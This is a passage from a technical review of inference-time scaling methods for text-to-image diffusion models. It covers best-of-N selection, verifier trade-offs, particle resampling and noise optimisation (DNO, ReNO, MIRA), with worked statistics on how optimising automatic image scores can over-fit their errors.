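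Selection can only exploit differences between the candidates, which helps to explain why photorealism hardly changed. DALL·E's decoder blurs every picture it produces, so choosing among them cannot remove the blur. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through the same decoder, people's preference for GLIDE in photorealism fell from 89 to 72 per cent at a temperature of 1.0.

### What best-of-N buys

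Take all the images that a model might draw for one prompt. Measure both score and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal, an image with score r has an expected quality of ρr. This also holds for the winner of a best-of-N contest, because the contest looks only at scores. Write m for the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

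expected gain in score = m

expected gain in quality = ρ · m

For N = 96, m is about 2.5. With ρ = 0.5, the selected image's quality is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of about 89 per cent of the model's ordinary images for that prompt. Doubling N to 192 would add only another 0.12 standard deviations.

A similar calculation shows how far selection moves the images from the model's original distribution. Let F(x) be the share of the model's images that score lower than image x. Any of the N draws can win, and the other N − 1 must then score lower, so the winner has the density

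p_N(x) = N · F(x)^(N−1) · p(x)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is the average logarithm of N · F^(N−1) over winning images. For a winner, F behaves like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ties between scores make the divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

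| N | Gain in score | Gain in quality if ρ = 0.5 | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 96 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 3.57 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.55 |

Since F is at most 1, keeping the best of N images can make any image at most N times as likely as before, whereas gradient guidance has no such limit.

### Where the normal model fails

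The normal model's result that drawing more images never lowers expected quality depends on rare images behaving like common ones. Suppose one image in 100 has a quirk that gives it a score of 5, far above the ordinary images, although its quality is 2 standard deviations below average. The other 99 follow the normal model with ρ = 0.5. The expected gain in quality is then 0.42 at N = 4 and 0.45 at N = 16, but −0.76 at N = 96. A batch of 96 has a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one quirky image, in which case a quirky image gets the highest score and is kept.

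Selection alone causes this over-optimisation, and a routine check could easily miss it. Score and quality still have a correlation of about 0.35 across all the images in the example, and a test on a few dozen ordinary images would probably include no quirky ones.

Quality can also have a ceiling. If a prompt asks for six keys, an image either has six or it doesn't. With a verifier that counts correctly, the probability of getting a correct image from N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single draw is correct. At p = 0.05, 96 draws succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so further draws can add less than one percentage point. If the model never produces six keys, selection cannot help.

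The relevant ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings among images for the same prompt. Across images from different prompts, a score may agree with people largely because some prompts are easy and others hard. That agreement doesn't help best-of-N choose an image, because best-of-N only compares images for the same prompt.

### Four verifiers on FLUX

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran best-of-N on FLUX.1-dev with the 200 prompts of DrawBench. (Nanye Ma, who led this work, is not the Ma behind HPSv3.) Each image took 30 runs of the network, so the search budget of 2,880 runs per prompt allowed 96 candidates.

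Their verifiers were the aesthetic score, CLIP score, ImageReward and a rank ensemble of all three. For the ensemble, they ranked the 96 candidates by each score and kept the image with the best average rank, which avoids combining scores that have different units. They also had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google that was not used in the search, rate every selected image on five qualities. Their CLIP score is the captioning version, so a score of 0.71 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28.

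| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Rank ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by either aesthetic score or CLIP score lowered the other score. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, meaning that the search over-fits the biases of its verifier. They suggest that the aesthetic score is higher for highly stylised images that stray from the prompt, while CLIP score is higher for images that match the text, even if they look worse.

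The normal model explains the losses without any over-fitting. It predicts that selecting on score A changes score B by the gain from selecting on B itself, multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. Selecting on CLIP score changed the aesthetic score by −0.11, while selecting on the aesthetic score itself raised it by 0.59, which implies a correlation of −0.19. In the other direction, the corresponding changes in CLIP score were −0.02 and 0.11, which implies a correlation of −0.18. The two estimates agree, as the model requires, although the second is very rough because CLIP score is rounded to two decimals. For the aesthetic score and ImageReward, both directions give 0.03. For CLIP score and ImageReward, they give 0.41 and 0.27, a difference that rounding could explain.

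These correlations also predict the ensemble's results, if averaging ranks is roughly the same as adding standardised scores. Averaging the two estimates for each pair gives correlations of −0.18, 0.03 and 0.34. The sum of the three scores then has a variance of 3 + 2(−0.18 + 0.03 + 0.34) = 3.38 and a standard deviation of 1.84. The aesthetic score's correlation with the sum is (1 − 0.18 + 0.03) / 1.84 = 0.46, so selecting on the ensemble should raise the aesthetic score by 0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27, to 6.06. The same method predicts a CLIP score of 0.78 and an ImageReward score of 1.43. The measured values were 6.06 for the aesthetic score, 0.77 for CLIP score and 1.41 for ImageReward.

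At N = 96 on FLUX, the losses look like a steady trade-off between two slightly opposed scores. Such a trade-off begins with the second candidate. With over-optimisation, the loss would grow faster than the gain in the verifier's own score.

Gemini's marks rose under every verifier, and most under the ensemble. Given the gains under the three separate scores, the normal model predicts a gain of about 3.5 for the ensemble, and the actual gain was 3.9. The ensemble probably does well because the three scores make largely different errors, which partly cancel when their ranks are averaged.

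Most of the increase had little to do with how well the model rendered the pictures. In a run with 64 search iterations and the ensemble as verifier, FLUX's marks were:

| Quality | No search | 64 search iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to the prompt | 89.35 | 93.83 |
| Originality | 67.58 | 75.38 |
| Visual quality | 93.00 | 93.57 |
| Internal consistency | 97.04 | 97.04 |
| Emotional resonance | 73.99 | 79.34 |

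Originality and emotional resonance accounted for more than two thirds of the total rise, while visual quality barely changed. Ma and colleagues describe the grader as an effective stand-in for human preferences, but they did not ask any people, and language-model graders have their own biases.

The choice of held-out metric also affects their claim that search can make up for a smaller model. With search, PixArt-Σ, a smaller diffusion model, matched or beat FLUX without search on all four measures, using about a tenth of the computation. But the ensemble had used three of those measures to select PixArt-Σ's images. On the fourth, Gemini's score, PixArt-Σ already led by 84.67 to 84.29 before search, and search raised its score to 85.62.

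### Correctness under aesthetic selection

T2I-CompBench tests whether images follow their prompts in six categories. A question-answering model called BLIP-VQA checks colour, shape and texture, and an object detector called UniDet checks spatial relations and numbers of objects. For complex prompts, the benchmark combines both with CLIP score. Ma and colleagues gave each search 1,920 network runs, enough for 64 candidates:

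| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIP score | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Rank ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

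Selecting on the aesthetic score lowered five of the six results. With 300 prompts per category and two images for each, only the drop in texture is large enough to distinguish from sampling error. Such small drops are perhaps surprising, because the aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account. The ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in every category, although Gemini had scored it higher on DrawBench. A verifier that improves general appeal can therefore hurt when the aim is correctness.

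ImageReward's lead on colour, shape and texture should count for less, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and BLIP-VQA scores those categories. Some of the lead could come from errors that the two networks share. The gains in spatial relations and number are better evidence of real improvement, because UniDet, which scores them, is a different kind of network.

Some researchers use the same models as both verifier and judge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, used BLIP-VQA and UniDet as verifiers on this benchmark, which is fair for their purpose of comparing search methods. Their depth-first search, which returns to a noisier state whenever the score falls below a threshold, matched best-of-N with as little as half the computation. These results show how efficiently a method raises these scores, but they provide no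 independent evidence that the pictures got better.

### Selecting on FID, and the loss of variety

Ma and colleagues first studied selection on ImageNet classes, using SiT-XL and up to 256 candidates per image. In one experiment, they selected images directly on the evaluation metric. For the Inception Score, they kept the candidate to which the Inception network gave the highest probability of belonging to the requested class. FID is computed over a set of images, so they started with 1,024 random images, then repeatedly generated several candidate batches and added the one that brought the set's feature statistics closest to those of real images, until they had 50,000 images. Both metrics improved substantially as the number of candidates increased. They present the result only as a proof of concept, because a search normally doesn't have access to the metric used to evaluate its results.

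The loss of variety appeared when ordinary classifiers served as verifiers, with images selected by the class score of CLIP or of DINO (an image network with a classifier on top). As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept rising, but FID got worse after a certain point. Precision rose and recall fell, so individual images looked more like typical members of their class while the set covered less of the variety of real images.

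In the normal model, best-of-96 reduces the standard deviation of the verifier's score to about 0.43 of its original value. A classifier's score isn't designed to favour an unusual dog over a typical one, so selection moves each image towards the same kind of picture. FID also responds to the shift in the average image, which in a single dimension would matter more than the narrower spread. Across 1,000 classes, however, the shifts can partly cancel in the overall average. Ma and colleagues consider the loss of variety the main cause of the worse FID, and the fall in recall supports this. DrawBench could not have revealed the loss because only one image was selected for each prompt.

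To slow the over-fitting, Ma and colleagues tried two kinds of local search. Zero-order search starts from one random noise, tries a few noises at a fixed distance from it, moves to the one whose image scores best, and repeats. (Gradient-based methods instead calculate which change to the noise would raise the score.) Search over paths adds fresh noise to half-finished images, removes some of it along several routes, and continues from the best results.

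Each local search stays near its random starting point, so the set of images keeps more variety. On ImageNet, FID worsened less with both methods, while the Inception Score continued to rise. With larger steps in zero-order search, FID again began to worsen after about 1,000 network runs.

On DrawBench, the slower over-fitting of local search brought no visible benefit, and local search seems mainly to have raised the verifier's score more slowly than best-of-N. With ImageReward as the verifier, best-of-96 raised the ImageReward score by 0.61 and the held-out Gemini score by 2.80. Zero-order search at the same budget raised them by 0.53 and 1.93, so it gained less on the Gemini score per point of ImageReward. Search over paths, the other local method, had nearly the same result as zero-order search. When images were selected by aesthetic score, all three methods raised the Gemini score by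 about 3 points per point of aesthetic score.

Using different networks for different parts of the search is another remedy. Zhang and colleagues steered an unconditional ImageNet model towards a class with a classifier's gradient and then chose the best of several results. In one version the same classifier did both jobs, and in the other a second classifier did the choosing. A third classifier measured the accuracy:

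| Images per choice | One verifier: accuracy | Two verifiers: accuracy | One verifier: FID | Two verifiers: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% | 188.5 | 178.4 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% | 171.5 | 151.2 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% | 155.7 | 127.8 |

The advantage of selecting with a second classifier grew with the number of images. If the gradient has produced a pattern that the first classifier wrongly scores highly, that classifier will also give the image a high score during selection. A second classifier with different weaknesses can give it a low score. The results cover only two classes, and both verifiers were vision transformers, so the advantage might have been larger with less similar networks.

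### Images the model could have drawn anyway

Ma and colleagues defend selection, arguing that it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the chosen images remain within the distribution the model learned and only the balance between them shifts. They contrast this with fine-tuning on the aesthetic score or CLIP score, which Clark and colleagues had found could collapse a model's output to a single high-scoring type of picture. They also point out that the opposing score fell by only about 2 per cent, and that Gemini's scores rose even when these two verifiers chose the images.

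Best-of-N returns only images that the model could have drawn, but this protects against rare faults more than common ones, because selection can make a fault at most N times as likely. If a fault appears in one image in a million, best-of-96 can return it at most about once in 10,000 prompts. The pixel patterns needed to attack CLIP are probably far rarer than that, so best-of-N is a much safer way to use CLIP than following its gradient. But a fault that appears in one image in 100 can appear in up to 62 per cent of best-of-96 results. Models draw oversaturated pictures, extra limbs and missing objects often enough for selection to find them.

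The 2 per cent figure also understates the loss, because these scores vary little between images for the same prompt. A gain of 0.59 from 96 draws implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 in the aesthetic score for a given prompt. The loss of 0.11 under CLIP selection is nearly half a standard deviation. Under the normal model, the average selected image scores higher on aesthetics than only about a third of FLUX's ordinary images for the same prompt.

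### Verifiers for an autoregressive model

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) repeated the comparison of verifiers on Infinity-2B, a model that builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine, choosing discrete codes at each stage. They also compared best-of-N with beam search, which keeps a few partial pictures, completes each in several ways, scores the results and continues from the partial pictures whose completions scored highest. Because beam search can reuse the early stages, it produced 390 candidate images with 2,730 network runs, whereas best-of-N needs 5,070.

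| Search with 390 images | Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-N | Aesthetic score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Beam search | Aesthetic score | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-N | CLIP score | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Beam search | CLIP score | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Best-of-N | ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Beam search | ImageReward | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
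| Best-of-N | Rank ensemble | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Beam search | Rank ensemble | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

There was again a trade-off between the aesthetic score and the CLIP score. Beam search raised every verifier score more than best-of-N did, and no held-out score in the table was lower than under best-of-N. Stronger optimisation therefore did not bring larger losses on these measures, although faults that don't affect any of the three scores could still have become more common.

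Riise and colleagues fitted the expected best score with a straight line in log N, up to N = 500. The normal model predicts slightly slower growth, and it also fits the published averages well. The gains in aesthetic score were 0.86, 1.02 and 1.13 for 54, 195 and 390 images. Dividing them by the normal model's values for m gives 0.38, 0.37 and 0.38, which would all be equal if the fit were perfect. The scores themselves are therefore close to normal at these sizes, but this doesn't establish that score and quality are jointly normal, the assumption that would rule out over-optimisation.

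Selecting for one quality can sacrifice another, as one of their examples shows. Of 390 candidates for the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the one with the highest aesthetic score was attractive but had no ring. The pictures that scored highest on the other verifiers followed the prompt but had badly drawn hands.

They also added a verifier that can reason about a scene to some extent, LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing the best of 195 images on an extended version of T2I-CompBench gave these results:

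| Category | No selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Rank ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Number | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
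| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score lowered texture scores here too, so the drop is not specific to FLUX. LLaVA-OneVision was far better than ImageReward at spatial relations, while ImageReward was slightly better on colour, shape and texture. Riise and colleagues conclude that a light verifier is enough for simple attributes, but spatial relations need a model that can reason. That is plausible, but ImageReward leads in exactly the three categories scored by BLIP-VQA, and both are built on BLIP, which could also explain its small lead. LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds per image and ImageReward takes 25. Infinity-2B needs only 800 milliseconds to generate an image, so using LLaVA-OneVision adds considerably to the total time.

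The paper's main DrawBench comparison sets Infinity-2B against FLUX, which has six times as many parameters. With search, FLUX has an aesthetic score of 6.38, a CLIP score of 0.82 and an ImageReward of 1.58, while Infinity-2B has 7.75, 0.86 and 1.68. Each number comes from the run that selected images by that score, so no single sampler produced all three results for either model, and none of the six numbers is a held-out measurement. With the rank ensemble, which uses one sampler for all three scores, beam search on Infinity-2B still beat FLUX, by 6.92 to 6.06, 0.79 to 0.77 and 1.50 to 1.41. But beam search used about four times as many candidates, and the ensemble had selected on all three scores.

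GenEval provides better evidence because it was not part of the ensemble. Beam search raised Infinity-2B's overall GenEval score from 67 to 83 per cent, with the largest gains in counting objects and placing them correctly.

### Resampling images while they form

Best-of-N uses as much computation on unpromising images as on promising ones. Particle resampling instead selects images during sampling. The sampler works on several images at once, called particles. At certain steps, it estimates the finished image for each particle, scores the estimates, and replaces low-scoring particles with copies of high-scoring ones.

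Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe a general version called Feynman–Kac steering. Its aim is to draw images from

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λR(x))

where p is the model's own distribution and λ sets how strongly the score R counts. At each check, a particle receives a weight G, and the sampler draws the next set of particles with probabilities proportional to these weights. The weights along a particle's whole path must multiply to exp(λR). One way to achieve this is to base each weight on the rise in the estimated score since the previous check, so that the intermediate values cancel. If four particles have risen by 0, 1, 1 and 2 and λ is 1, their weights are 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4. The last one then receives about 2.1 of the four places on average, and the first about 0.3.

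In the normal model, this target diverges less from the original distribution than best-of-N does for the same gain in average score. It raises the average score by λ and leaves the spread unchanged, with a divergence of λ²/2. A gain of 2.49 standard deviations, which is what best-of-96 achieves, takes a divergence of 3.1 nats instead of 3.6. However, a sampler with few particles only approximates the target, and repeated copying makes the final images more alike. As λ becomes very large, only the highest-scoring image remains. A related method, SVDD, is designed to approach that limit by keeping only the best particle at each step and copying it.

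Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward, without using its gradient, and measured prompt fidelity with GenEval. Steering improved GenEval results, so at least part of the gain was not specific to ImageReward. With three particles, Stable Diffusion 2.1 beat a fine-tuned version of the larger Stable Diffusion XL on GenEval while using less computation. But GenEval does not detect oversaturation or a loss of variety.

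Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines resampling with the score's gradient. According to *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), DAS aims at the same kind of target but introduces the score gradually by raising λ from 0 at the noisiest step to its full value at the end. The gradient shifts each denoising step towards a higher score, much as in CLIP guidance.

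DAS then adjusts the particles' weights to correct for the shift. A particle loses weight if the gradient has moved it to a point that the unguided model would rarely sample. For example, suppose the model's next step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the gradient moves the mean to 1. DAS multiplies the weight of a particle that lands on 2 by exp(−2) / exp(−0.5), or 0.22, and the weight of one that lands on 0 by 1.65. As the number of particles grows, weighted averages over them converge to those of the target distribution. CLIP guidance in GLIDE made no such correction.

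That guarantee concerns the target distribution, which includes the score's error. An extra point of error raises a particle's weight as much as an extra point of quality. The correction keeps the sampler's output from ending up further from the model's distribution than the target is. With more particles, the output matches the target more closely, including the extra weight the target gives to images that the score overrates.

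## Optimising the starting noise

Noise optimisation starts from one random noise sample and changes it repeatedly so that the finished image scores higher. Like CLIP guidance in GLIDE, it follows the score's gradient, but it changes only the starting noise and leaves the denoising steps as they are. Keeping the ordinary sampler does not rule out the strange results of a gradient attack, because the method can find noise that the sampler would almost never receive by chance. Some of the resulting images no longer show what the prompt asks for.

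### Gradient ascent through the sampler

Once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, the image depends only on the noise. Write G(z, c) for the image that the sampler makes from noise z and prompt c. With DDIM, z is just the starting noise. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, z includes all those later draws too. In each iteration, the sampler generates an image, a model scores it, and backpropagation carries the gradient back through the scoring model and every denoising step to the noise:

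z ← z + ℓ · ∇_z R(G(z, c), c)

In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) adjusted both the starting noise and the noise added at each of 50 steps. A compressed image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, so their method, DNO, adjusts about 835,000 numbers. The score rose faster than when they adjusted the starting noise alone. They also proved that a small enough step size ℓ never lowers the expected score. The proof concerns only the automatic score R, so it holds even if the whole increase is scoring error and the images are no better.

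They ran DNO on three scores, one at a time, and compared it with best-of-N. The table shows HPSv2 multiplied by 100, to match the usual scale:

| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 27.8 | 21.11 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.75 | 28.5 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 30.3 | 23.17 |
| DNO | about 5 minutes | 8.59 | 32.4 | 25.13 |
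| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 29.8 | 22.09 |

At two seconds per image, best-of-N can generate about 300 candidates in ten minutes. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 300 lies about 2.9 standard deviations above average. Best-of-N's gain of 1.16 in aesthetic score then implies a standard deviation of 0.40, which makes DNO's gain of 3.22 about eight standard deviations. Random sampling would reach that level about once in 10¹⁵ images. The real distribution may have a thicker tail, but no practical number of draws would match DNO's gain.

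### The ReNO objective

Backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps is slow, and the gradient can vanish or explode on the way. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, avoided both problems by using models that generate an image in one step, such as SDXL-Turbo. Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, write ReNO's objective as

ε* = argmax over ε of [ Σ_i λ_i · R_i(G(ε, c), c) − L_reg(ε) ]

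Here ε is the starting noise, the R_i are scores such as CLIP score and PickScore, the λ_i are their weights, and L_reg is a penalty on unusual noise. The penalty depends only on the length of the noise vector. A vector of d independent standard normal values almost always has a length close to √d. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of length r is

K(r) = (d − 1) · log r − r²/2

K is highest at r = √(d − 1), and L_reg is −K times a weight. SDXL-Turbo's noise has d = 16,384 values, so K peaks at a length of about 128. Near the peak, K falls by roughly the square of the distance from it, so K is about 4 lower for a vector of length 130.

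ReNO takes 10 to 50 iterations and 20 to 50 seconds per image. Eyring and colleagues report that it raised some scores on T2I-CompBench and GenEval by over 20 per cent and also improved results in user studies.

### Black rabbits and a missing fly

Optimising the starting noise can push a model's output outside its usual range even when the sampler is unchanged. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to generate points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then optimised the noise for a score that was highest at (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 steps, every generated point was outside the ring. They attribute this to the network, which was trained only on typical Gaussian noise and so can make large errors on noise from regions that random draws almost never reach.

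Two image tests used scores that conflict with the prompt. One asked for a black animal, such as "black rabbit", while raising brightness, the average of all pixel values. The other asked for a white animal, such as "white chicken", while raising darkness. In one run, a "black duck" had turned white after 50 iterations. The failure is easy to see, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the score, because brightness isn't meant to measure whether a picture shows a black duck. The tests show that an optimiser can sacrifice qualities its score doesn't measure, such as how well the image matches the prompt.

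The aesthetic score is also computed without the prompt. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran DNO with the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic score as the target. The score rose and the fly disappeared. In a similar test with JPEG compressibility, which is higher for smaller files, a blue pig faded into a nearly blank image. Papers in this field usually call such results reward hacking.

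### Penalties on untypical noise

DNO has its own penalty, which checks more than the length of the noise. It cuts z into m short pieces z_i of k values each (k = 2 by default) and measures how far their mean is from zero and their covariance from the identity matrix:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i‖

M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖

Two standard inequalities limit the probability that random noise strays so far:

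p₁ = min{ 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / 2k), 1 }

p₂ = min{ 2 · exp(−m · max(√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)² / 2), 1 }

(The paper has "max" in place of the outer "min", which must be a misprint, because the limit would then never fall below 1.) The optimiser maximises the score plus γ times the average of log p₁ + log p₂ over random shufflings of the noise. The added term penalises, for example, a vector of 16,384 zeros, which random draws never come near even though the Gaussian density is highest there. The vector's mean is exactly 0, as it should be, but its M₂ is 1, which makes p₂ smaller than 10⁻²⁸⁰.

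In the brightness and darkness tests, over 1,000 random seeds, the penalty slightly slowed the rise in the optimised score and kept the CLIP score higher throughout. Tang and colleagues also compared pairs of images of almost equal brightness or darkness, one made with the penalty and one without. The animals kept their colour more often with the penalty, and the extra light or darkness went into the background. Comparing images at equal scores is a good design because a penalty that only slowed the optimiser would show no benefit. When they optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty also stopped two held-out metrics, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling.

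Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, compared five such penalties on a one-step version of FLUX. Their premise was that noise can have the right length and still contain a pattern. For example, a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has almost exactly the length at which ReNO's penalty is lowest. When they started with a checkerboard and optimised only the penalty, the pattern was still strong after 10,000 iterations with a length penalty and faintly visible with DNO's penalty.

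Their own penalty pushes the average of the noise values towards 0 and their root mean square towards 1. It also uses a Fourier transform, which splits the noise into waves of different frequencies. Random noise contains all frequencies at similar strength, while a pattern is concentrated in a few. The penalty shuffles the values, averages the wave strengths in groups of 16, and compares each average with 0.875, which is close to the value expected for Gaussian noise.

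They then optimised the aesthetic score for 500 iterations on a list of animal prompts. Every 100 iterations, they plotted it against two held-out metrics, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Without a penalty, the aesthetic score kept rising while both held-out scores steadily declined, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. The new penalty gave the highest scores on all three measures and a better trade-off than all the older penalties, including ReNO's and DNO's. With PickScore as the target, the gains under the simpler penalties levelled off early.

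Hwang and colleagues independently tested the ReNO and DNO penalties, but not either full method. ReNO combines several scores and stops after at most 50 iterations, whereas they used one score and ten times as many iterations. They had no human judges, so the comparison relies on HPSv2 and ImageReward, which, like the aesthetic score, may be higher for vivid pictures.

### What a noise penalty cannot detect

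Suppose the score depends on a single direction in the noise, which weights all 16,384 values equally, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. Moving the noise by 8 units in that direction raises the score by eight standard deviations, about as much as DNO gained in five minutes. Each value changes by only 1/16, and the length of the noise vector grows from 128 to 128.25. Random vectors vary in length by about 0.7, so the new length is well within the normal range.

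ReNO's K falls by only about 0.06. DNO's penalty would usually not change, since p₂ stays at 1 until the covariance is off by about 6 per cent, and this shift changes the covariance by 0.4 per cent. Shuffling the values hides the direction, so a Fourier check on shuffled noise would not detect the shift either. Real samplers don't respond so simply, but the example shows that noise can pass all these tests and still give a score that random sampling would never reach. The penalties remove some bad images by excluding noise with visible irregularities, but they set no limit on the score's error.

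### MIRA's penalty on the images

Zhai and colleagues argue that a penalty has to act on the images because closeness in the noise does not imply closeness in the images. They show pictures that changed markedly after a tiny change to the noise. They also give a proof for a simple process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ (greater than 1) and adds noise of variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the results from two starting points z₁ and z₂ is approximately

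(θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

With σ = 1, the factor is 1.5 for θ = 2 and about 50 for θ = 10. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, no single limit holds for all models. But a trained model has fixed weights, and in this example a fixed θ gives a limit. The argument also doesn't quite fit the DNO and ReNO penalties, which measure how typical the new noise is rather than its distance from the starting noise.

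The ideal MIRA loss, which the optimiser minimises, would be

−R(x₀, c) + β · KL( p(x₀ | z, c) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀, c) )

where z₀ is the original noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence for real images, so MIRA replaces it with a difference between two sums. For each run of the sampler, let

S = Σ_t σ_t² · ‖s(x_t | z, c)‖²

where s is the network's predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed, and σ_t² is the variance at step t. Algorithm 1 of the paper then works as follows:

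1. Draw z₀, run the sampler, and record its sum as S₀.
2. Run the sampler with the current noise z to get an image and its sum S.
3. Compute the loss −R + β(S₀ − S).
4. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

If S falls from 100 to 90 and β is 0.2, the penalty is 2, so the change is a net gain only if the score rises by more than 2. But if S rises to 110, the penalty becomes a bonus of 2. A true divergence cannot be negative, so S₀ − S is not really a measure of distance.

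The derivation has a more basic problem. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues optimise the noise of every step, as DNO does. Once all of that noise is fixed, the sampler can produce only one image, and the KL divergence between two such one-image distributions is infinite if the images differ. MIRA's penalty is therefore best treated as a heuristic that has to be justified by tests.

Their drift measurements are one such test. Over 50 iterations, S₀ − S grew steadily under DNO and stayed near zero under MIRA. This is unsurprising, since only MIRA's loss contains that quantity. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on CLIP features, is better evidence because MIRA does not optimise it. The CMMD from 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. Both measures would also be low for a method that hardly changed the images.

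### The 80.30 per cent win rate

Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, with 50 iterations of 100 sampling steps each. DNO kept its own noise penalty. The main judge was GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, which saw two images and chose one. Its instructions put the prompt and the target score first, but they also asked for natural lighting and no overly vivid colours. That counts against the typical faults of DNO's images. The results on 45 animal prompts, with the aesthetic score as the target, were:

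| Method | Time per image | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Win rate against ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2 seconds | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| Best of 50 | 1.6 minutes | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 minutes | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |

DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the DNO picture to the ordinary one only 42 per cent of the time. With 45 prompts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be 50 per cent. Even then, a very large gain in score would have produced no gain in preference.

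In the human study, 100 anonymous volunteers compared images from MIRA and DNO through an online form. They saw two pictures for the same prompt in random order and chose the one they would rather receive, weighing faithfulness to the prompt against looks as they saw fit. The study used at most 50 images to save the volunteers' time. MIRA won 80.30 per cent of the comparisons, with "neither/both" answers counted as half a win.

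The volunteers' preference for MIRA's pictures is too strong to be chance, but MIRA's penalty may explain little of it. MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28 points, less than best-of-50 did in a third of the time. If its pictures are close to the originals, the volunteers were largely choosing between ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures and heavily over-optimised ones. In Tang and colleagues' runs, which started from the same average score, DNO passed MIRA's final score within one minute. Comparing MIRA with DNO stopped at that point would have been a better test of the penalty.

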